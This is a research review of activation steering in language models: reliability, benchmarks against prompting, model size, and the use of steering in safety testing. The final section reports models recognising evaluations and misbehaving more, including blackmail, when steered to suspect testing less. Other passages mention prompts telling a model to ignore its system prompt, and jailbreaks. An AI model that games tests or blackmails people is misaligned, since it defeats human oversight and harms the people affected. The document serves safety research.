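The experiments used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Simple classifiers recognised a concept from an activation's direction almost as well as from the whole activation, but did little better than guessing from its length alone. Length still affected how well the models wrote. Under strong steering ($\gamma = 0.7$), making the residual stream vector 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed scores on the steering task.

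Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more room for information besides the concept. This is hard to accept as it stands, because layer normalisation gives the next layer practically the same input at either length. But a longer vector does reduce the relative weight of everything that later layers add, as in Mini's account. Perhaps strong rotation causes later layers to add something harmful, which has less effect when the vector is longer.

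Steering is also far riskier along some directions than others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures how abruptly a model's behaviour responds to small changes in a steering vector, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of a behavioural loss. The Hessian's leading eigenvectors are the "sharp" directions. In three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, steering along these directions moved behaviour the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the test. A vector with a large component along a sharp direction could therefore fail at a coefficient where another vector works. This might also explain the difference between the anger and wedding vectors, but the experiments did not include GPT-2-XL.

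Items 1.5 and 6.6 have partly succeeded. There is a proof for the extreme case, and moving activations back towards normal repairs some of the damage at lower strengths. But choosing a coefficient still takes trial and error. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the coefficient at which the text becomes incoherent and searching below it.

### Whether larger models are harder to steer

If stronger models resist weak steering and still break under strong steering, the useful range of steering strengths could disappear. A 2026 post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, reports a small test of this in Google's Gemma 3 models. It used a vector that Claude made by subtracting the word "hawk" from the word "owl" in a sentence about the caracara, which is a falcon. At each of a range of coefficients, the models had to say what type of bird a caracara is, and the measure was the number of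 answers containing "owl". Five simple Python problems tested the models' abilities.

The smaller models had a range of coefficients at which they wrongly called the bird an owl but could still write code. The larger models became incoherent before they made that mistake. The author repeated the test in the three smallest models with two more questions, about geography and planets, and the range was again narrower the larger the model. The author chose false facts to imitate a practical use of steering, making a model believe that nobody is testing it.

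A test with three questions, five coding problems and one of the simplest steering methods can't establish a trend. Commenters recommended steering at more layers and using more varied questions. One suggested that larger models may have more complicated activation patterns, so adding a straight vector pushes activations out of their normal range sooner. That would be a problem with the method, and one that follows the patterns might avoid it. Another commenter had steered Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters with a different method and had seen no clear limit with size.

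The author accepted much of this and suspected that false facts are unusually hard to steer towards, since larger models may store a fact redundantly across many layers. The difference between model sizes remained worrying because, even if better vectors restore the range, people relying on steering would have to keep finding better ones as models improve.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested more carefully whether a model can recover from steering while it writes, in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them with SAE features unrelated to those subjects. They set the strength separately for each feature so that first attempts at an answer averaged about 30 points out of 100. A judge model checked for explicit restarts and scored each attempt.

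In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while it was steered with a feature for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. The restart raised the answer's score from 0 to 75, although a stray reference to optical refraction remained. Such restarts improved 3.8% of the model's 4,877 steered answers, compared with less than 1% in four smaller models. None of the 7,892 answers generated without steering contained a restart.

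A control experiment by McKenzie and colleagues suggests that the model restarts mostly in response to the text already written, rather than because it detects interference in its activations, and that steering hinders the correction. When the unsteered model was given an off-topic opening to continue, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. The steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

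It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after restarting, because the vector is still being added. Giving the steered model a ready-made on-topic opening of the same length helped it much less than its own restart did. Zeroing 26 SAE features linked with self-correction reduced restarts by 25%, so those features play some part in restarting.

For now, Llama 3.3 70B recovers too rarely to stop steering from working, though the count leaves out answers that drifted back without an explicit restart. Simply telling the model to stop and get back on track when it goes off topic raised the share of improved answers to 14.8%. Some of the smaller models came from another family, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

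### Attention heads and function vectors

The residual stream mixes contributions from every earlier part of the model, so adding a vector to it reveals little about which parts matter. Item 5.3 is to look for those parts in known circuits, and item 6.1 is to work back from the wedding vector to the attention heads behind it.

Function vectors go in the opposite direction, from heads to a steering vector. Suppose the task is to give a word's opposite. Researchers show a model many prompts with ten worked examples each and record every head's average output. They then scramble the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task, put one head's recorded average back in, and see how much likelier the right answer becomes. The heads that help most form a set $A$, and the function vector is the sum of their averages:

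$$v_{\text{task}} = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in A} \bar a_{\ell j},$$

where $\bar a_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$. If the vector works, adding it at one layer makes the model perform the task with no examples in the prompt. In GPT-J, about ten heads were enough for most of the effect, which suggested that a few heads carry the task.

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and two other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. They tested function vectors on eleven tasks, including opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They tried every layer, sets of 2 to 1,024 attention heads, and multipliers from 0.5 to 64. Function vectors worked in Llama 2 7B, as earlier research had found, but were unreliable in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and in Llama 3.1 70B. Across the three methods, many models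 showed no improvement and some got worse.

With that much tuning, a badly chosen layer or strength is unlikely to explain the poor results. Da Silva and colleagues concluded that the methods depend too heavily on different models being similar inside. Item 5.3 has partly succeeded, since steering through selected heads works in some models and reveals something about them. For item 6.1, the result suggests that even if someone finds the heads behind the wedding effect in GPT-2-XL, another model may produce the same effect in a different way.

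### Several vectors, and smaller models

Items 5.1 and 5.2 are about adding several steering vectors at once, either to different heads in a layer or at different layers. The May 2023 team had already added a "Love" minus "Hate" vector at layer 6 and a wedding vector at layer 15, both with a coefficient of 5. The output became more loving on the prompt about hate and mentioned weddings more on the prompt about a friend. The team wrote that combining vectors this way "works sometimes".

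Li and colleagues' truthfulness method also steers many heads in several layers, but always towards one goal. Combining goals is harder, and layer normalisation may be one reason. If one vector is ten times as long as the stream, adding a second of the same length at the same position cuts the prompt's share from about 1/11 to 1/21. Both items have partly succeeded, with better results for many small additions towards one goal than for several goals at once.

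The remaining two items concern simpler models and model design. TinyStories models (item 6.3) can write simple children's stories with as few as one or two layers, so it would be feasible to follow a steering vector through the whole computation. LessWrong's index lists two tests of activation additions in small networks by Garrett Baker from May 2023, one of them in a network for recognising handwritten digits. Both came before the list, and neither used TinyStories. The experiments by Taimeskhanov and colleagues are more relevant because they found the same broad effects of steering strength in a model with only a few million parameters. These effects can evidently be studied in small models, but the experiments don't separate what each layer contributes.

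Item 6.2 is the question of whether steering depends on the activation function, the simple nonlinear operation inside each layer's feed-forward part. Steering has worked in GPT-2, OPT and Llama, which use GELU, ReLU and SwiGLU respectively, so it doesn't require any particular one. But those models also differ in size, training data and much else, so measuring the effect of the activation function alone would require training models that are otherwise identical. TinyStories models are small enough to do this with little compute.

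## Steering against prompting and fine-tuning, and where it is used, 2024 to 2026

In item 1.3 of *Open Problems in Activation Engineering*, the one most closely related to safety, Team Shard asked whether any activation additions steer reliably across many inputs, and whether they could "robustly avoid harmful behavior". The early results could not settle this because they were mostly averages. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) made Llama 2 more sycophantic on average, but many individual answers may have become less sycophantic.

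### How often steering goes the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual questions instead. They built CAA vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's personality and opinions, and steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. For each question $x$ they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that shows the behaviour, $y^+$, to the one that does not:

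$$m(x) = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-).$$

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Tan and colleagues repeated the measurement at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the results, and used its slope as their measure of steerability. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

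Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half the questions had a negative slope. Part of the variation came simply from whether the answer was labelled A or B. The vector worked better on one corrigibility dataset when the corrigible answer was B, and on a self-awareness dataset when the right answer was A. The team had already balanced the letters in the training pairs, but this evidently did not make the model equally easy to steer towards either letter.

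Steering vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked after the team added instructions for or against the behaviour, though less well on average. They transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people mostly want to use steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't show by itself.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, then looked for a way to predict which vectors would fail. They used 36 similar datasets and the same Llama model. About a third of the test questions moved in the wrong direction, with a range from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. The best clue was how far the training differences agree. With $d_i$ for the activation difference of pair $i$ and $v$ for the average of all the differences,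 agreement is the typical value of

$$\cos(d_i, v) = \frac{d_i \cdot v}{\|d_i\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Most differences pointed roughly along $v$ in datasets that steered well, but they scattered in the worst ones, where some were at right angles to $v$. When the differences agreed more in direction, effects were larger and fewer questions moved the wrong way. The link with larger effects may be partly arithmetic, because scattered differences average out to a short vector, which pushes less at the same coefficient. But a short vector should weaken the effect, not reverse it, so length alone would not explain the questions that moved the wrong way.

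With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from different samples of the same dataset already had cosine similarities above 0.99, so more data of the same kind would not have helped much. Braun concluded in his 2025 master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that a single linear direction is often too simple to capture how the model represents a behaviour. Tan and colleagues had also considered that some datasets might be poor or combine several behaviours. The same datasets tended to steer well or badly in both Llama and Qwen, which is consistent with both explanations.

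Anyone with a set of contrast pairs can compute their agreement before steering. Item 1.3 has partly worked out. Some vectors steer nearly every input in the intended direction, but CAA is far from robust for many behaviours.

### AxBench

None of this shows whether steering works better than simply asking the model. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on sets of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concepts came from machine-written labels for SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that incorporated it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. Most of the steering methods learned from these examples.

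The test was to answer ordinary instructions while bringing in the concept. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent answer that is full of the bridge but ignores the question therefore scores nothing. For each concept and steering method, the team tried 14 strengths, picked the best on five instructions and reported the score on five others.

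| Method | What it changes | Mean score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the input | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | activations, through a small trained function | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | weights, through small added matrices | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | activations, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | activations | 0.239 |
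| SAE feature | activations | 0.165 |
| Principal component | activations | 0.105 |

Prompting scored highest, using a prompt that another language model had written for each concept. The stronger methods also included a form of activation engineering, LoReFT. Wu, Arora and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, but it leaves the weights alone and edits activations while the model runs. Training to produce the desired text separates the stronger activation methods from the weak ones, but it did not guarantee a high score, since the simplest trained vector came last, at 0.026.

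The difference of averages is close to CAA, but AxBench's ordinary answers responded to different instructions from the answers with the concept, so the subtraction removes less of what is unrelated to the concept. The principal component came from activations on texts about the concept, after subtracting their average. This is the nearest published test of item 2.3, although it used a concept chosen in advance, and the result is discouraging. AxBench also tested how well each direction detects its concept in a text. The difference of averages and a linear probe were among the best detectors, but the probe scored only 0.098 at steering. Li and colleagues had also seen this mismatch between detection and steering.

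AxBench favors prompting, because many of its SAE labels describe single words or tokens rather than broad traits, and a prompt can easily ask for a word. Its scores may not carry over to goals like making a model more honest. Still, most of the list's fourth group has panned out. Item 4.3 was to find a better measure than counting wedding words, and both AxBench's score and Tan and colleagues' slope are much better. Item 4.1 was to assemble a varied set of additions for bulk tests, and AxBench also released trained directions for some 16,000 concepts. For item 4.2, a spreadsheet of everybody's ideas, no published attempt was found, and machine-written concept lists leave little need for one.

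### Steering Gemini

Turner and Mark Kurzeja had meanwhile tried to make steering useful in Google's Gemini, a leading commercial model. Turner's LessWrong post about the project is dated 31 January 2025, the same month as AxBench. The two hoped that a steering vector would improve performance beyond what prompting and fine-tuning achieve, need fewer examples, and be quick enough to build to counter a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training).

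CAA had worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that these results did not carry over to Gemini 1.5. The researchers therefore trained their vectors with bidirectional preference optimisation (BiPO), which others had published in 2024. BiPO adjusts a vector so that adding it makes the right answer more likely than the wrong one, and subtracting it does the reverse. For training data, the researchers used 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, the benchmark that Li and colleagues had also used.

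On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy on new TruthfulQA questions by 16 points. Putting the same 256 questions into the prompt as worked examples raised it from 74.6% to 78.8%, and LoRA fine-tuning raised it by 17.8 points. Even a single training step on one question raised it by more than 10 points. The benefit appeared to extend to HaluEval, a test of whether a model recognises made-up answers, where one score rose from 25% to 56%. An internal client at Google strongly preferred the steered model to one with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation).

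Nearly all the encouraging results reversed with the second version of Gemini 1.5. The vector did as well as before on TruthfulQA, raising the score from 75% to 92.6%, but worked examples in the prompt now reached 95%, and LoRA reached at least that. The vector also made free-form answers slightly worse, which Turner and Kurzeja confirmed by rating pairs of answers without knowing which was which. The internal client now strongly preferred the system prompt.

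The main change was that prompting worked better. Both new models seemed much better at following instructions and at learning from examples in the prompt. In hindsight, the first version had been unusually poor at learning from examples, so steering had outperformed a weak baseline.

Some of the early success was not real. The HaluEval data had the right and wrong answers swapped, so if every question had two options, the apparent rise from 25% to 56% was a fall from 75% to 44%. TruthfulQA also turned out to be a poor multiple-choice test, and the vector may only have helped the model detect patterns in how the test's answers are written. That would weaken both the 92.6% and the 95% as evidence of truthfulness.

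Turner concluded that researchers should read a representative sample of every dataset and check that the answers marked correct make sense. They should also test long answers early and use enough questions to tell a small gain from noise, since 256 validation questions were often too few. He advised testing the software continually, because days of work had been lost to faults in the underlying systems. He also found that BiPO did no better than ordinary preference training and recommended the simpler method.

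The project also bears on item 3.1, which proposes to sample 100 questions from various capability datasets and compare scores with and without steering. On multiple-choice tests, some vectors gained about 11 points on TruthfulQA at almost no cost. When the model had to reason step by step before answering, the vectors lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Turner and Kurzeja decided that a real product would need steering that switches on only when required. A sample of 100 questions would also miss small losses, since at 70% accuracy the standard error is

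$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100} \approx 4.6 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Item 3.1 has panned out as a practice, with larger samples than it proposed.

In October 2024, Turner wrote that he was proud of having developed steering vectors when colleagues he respected were sceptical. After Golden Gate Claude, he also wanted credit for seeing their importance so early. He says he worked on them between January 2023 and November 2024.

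By then Team Shard had begun to work on training. In summer 2024 it worked on gradient routing, which confines what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network. In 2025 the group found that removing a capability from a model, known as unlearning, is much harder to reverse if a fresh network is then trained to imitate the altered model. It also found that penalising a model only for its visible answers can make its written reasoning less revealing.

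### Better training narrows the gap

BiPO also did badly at AxBench's task. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is because BiPO rewards a vector for staying close to the original model's preferences, while the task calls for answers the original model would almost never write, such as one about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

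Their own method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), drops that restraint. For each instruction it uses one answer with the concept and one without. While the vector is added, training makes the answer with the concept likelier than the other. Training also does the opposite while removing the vector's direction $w$ from each activation $h$:

$$h \;\to\; h - \frac{\max(0,\; h\cdot w)}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

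This trains the same vector both to introduce a concept and to suppress it. The table gives AxBench scores for single vectors trained in three ways. "Text prediction" means training the vector only to make the answer that contains the concept more likely.

| Model | Prompting | BiPO | Text prediction | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
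| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | – | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | – | 1.228 | 1.269 |

RePS beats prompting in the smallest model and gets about four fifths of its score in the other three. The Gemma 2 results are from the better layers; at layer 31 of the 9B model, RePS scores only 0.624 against prompting's 1.072. The gap has still narrowed a great deal since AxBench, where steering with the difference of averages got about a quarter of prompting's score. In the two largest models, training on plain text prediction does nearly as well as RePS, so most of the progress there did not come from RePS's new objective. The RePS team had also started varying the coefficient at random during training, which made training much more stable, and had searched widely for good settings.

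Vectors have a clearer advantage over prompts when the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested 20 simple rules, suppressing a behaviour with either a system prompt or a subtracted vector while the user's message told the model to ignore its system prompt. In the 27B model, the vector scored 0.734, compared with 0.275 for a system prompt placed before the user's message and 0.135 for one placed after it. Larger models were better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Without an attack, prompting still suppressed concepts better. Against many-shot jailbreaking, which gives the model a long run of examples that break the rule, the vector did about as well as a system prompt placed last.

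This answers one part of item 1.4, whether the right addition can make a model more robust to prompt engineering. In the same item, Team Shard also suggested trying every prompting trick when building the vector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues had compared seven ways to build it, with and without instructions and worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but all worked on average and none was clearly best. The ideas in item 1.4 have therefore partly succeeded, since a vector can still work where a prompt fails, though the prompting tricks used to build it make little difference to how well it works.

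### Hiding the test from the model

Developers have found a use for steering in safety testing, where it matters less whether steering beats prompting on ordinary tasks. Models increasingly recognise safety tests and may behave better in them than they would in real use. Telling a model that a test is real use is unlikely to help, because the model may not believe it. A steering vector might make the model less suspicious.

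*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, a project from the MATS programme, tested steering on a model with a known habit. The researchers trained the model on documents that described it as using Python type hints, which are optional notes on data types in code, during evaluations but not in deployment. According to MATS, they then trained it to behave this way. A steering vector made the model write code as if deployed, even when the prompt contained a cue that it was being evaluated. The researchers had built the vector from the model before this training, so they did not need to know about the habit to find the vector. However, type hints are harmless, and a habit that arises by itself may be harder to suppress.

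Anthropic has used activation steering to test its own models before release. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, its researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 with SAE features related to evaluation and with contrast pairs about whether a scenario is real or fictional. The model then remarked less often that it was being tested. In a later Claude model, steering against a "Testing vs. Conversation" vector reduced such remarks and moderately increased misbehaviour, according to a passage from the model's system card, or safety report, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. The steered model misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did without steering, but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random control vectors had much smaller effects, which suggested that misbehaviour increased because the model was less aware of being tested.

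In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model, using a scenario in which the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone. The most detailed account of the results is Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post, so the details should be treated with some caution. The team made its control vectors from pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with testing. One pair differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top or the bottom shelf. The vector from that pair changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector built to suppress awareness of evaluation. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it never did, and it often said that it was in a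 test.

If this holds up, a change in behaviour after steering doesn't by itself show that the model had been gaming the test. The result may differ from Anthropic's partly because of the controls. Mack had found that random vectors usually have little effect on a network's output, whereas the difference between two real sentences probably lies along directions that later layers use. A random vector would then be too easy to beat to serve as a good control. The models also differ, and *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) had reported that awareness of a test affects safety differently from one open model to another.

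The UK team still thought that Anthropic had probably found real gaming of evaluations, and it had some early success with vectors that change what the model treats as the purpose of a test. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, by other researchers, describes a vector built from 270 contrast pairs about who is judging the work. Steering towards a human evaluator made a model behave better in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, and steering towards an automated grader made it behave worse. In a third scenario, about blackmail, the only effect was a slight improvement in the opposite direction.

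*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* distinguishes recognising a test from acting on it. In a model trained to behave differently when tested, steering along one direction for test recognition increased test-like behaviour without a matching increase in remarks about being tested. A drop in such remarks is therefore weak evidence that a vector has stopped the model from suspecting a test. A tester would also need to show that the vector against test awareness changes behaviour more than control vectors built from many unrelated sentence pairs.
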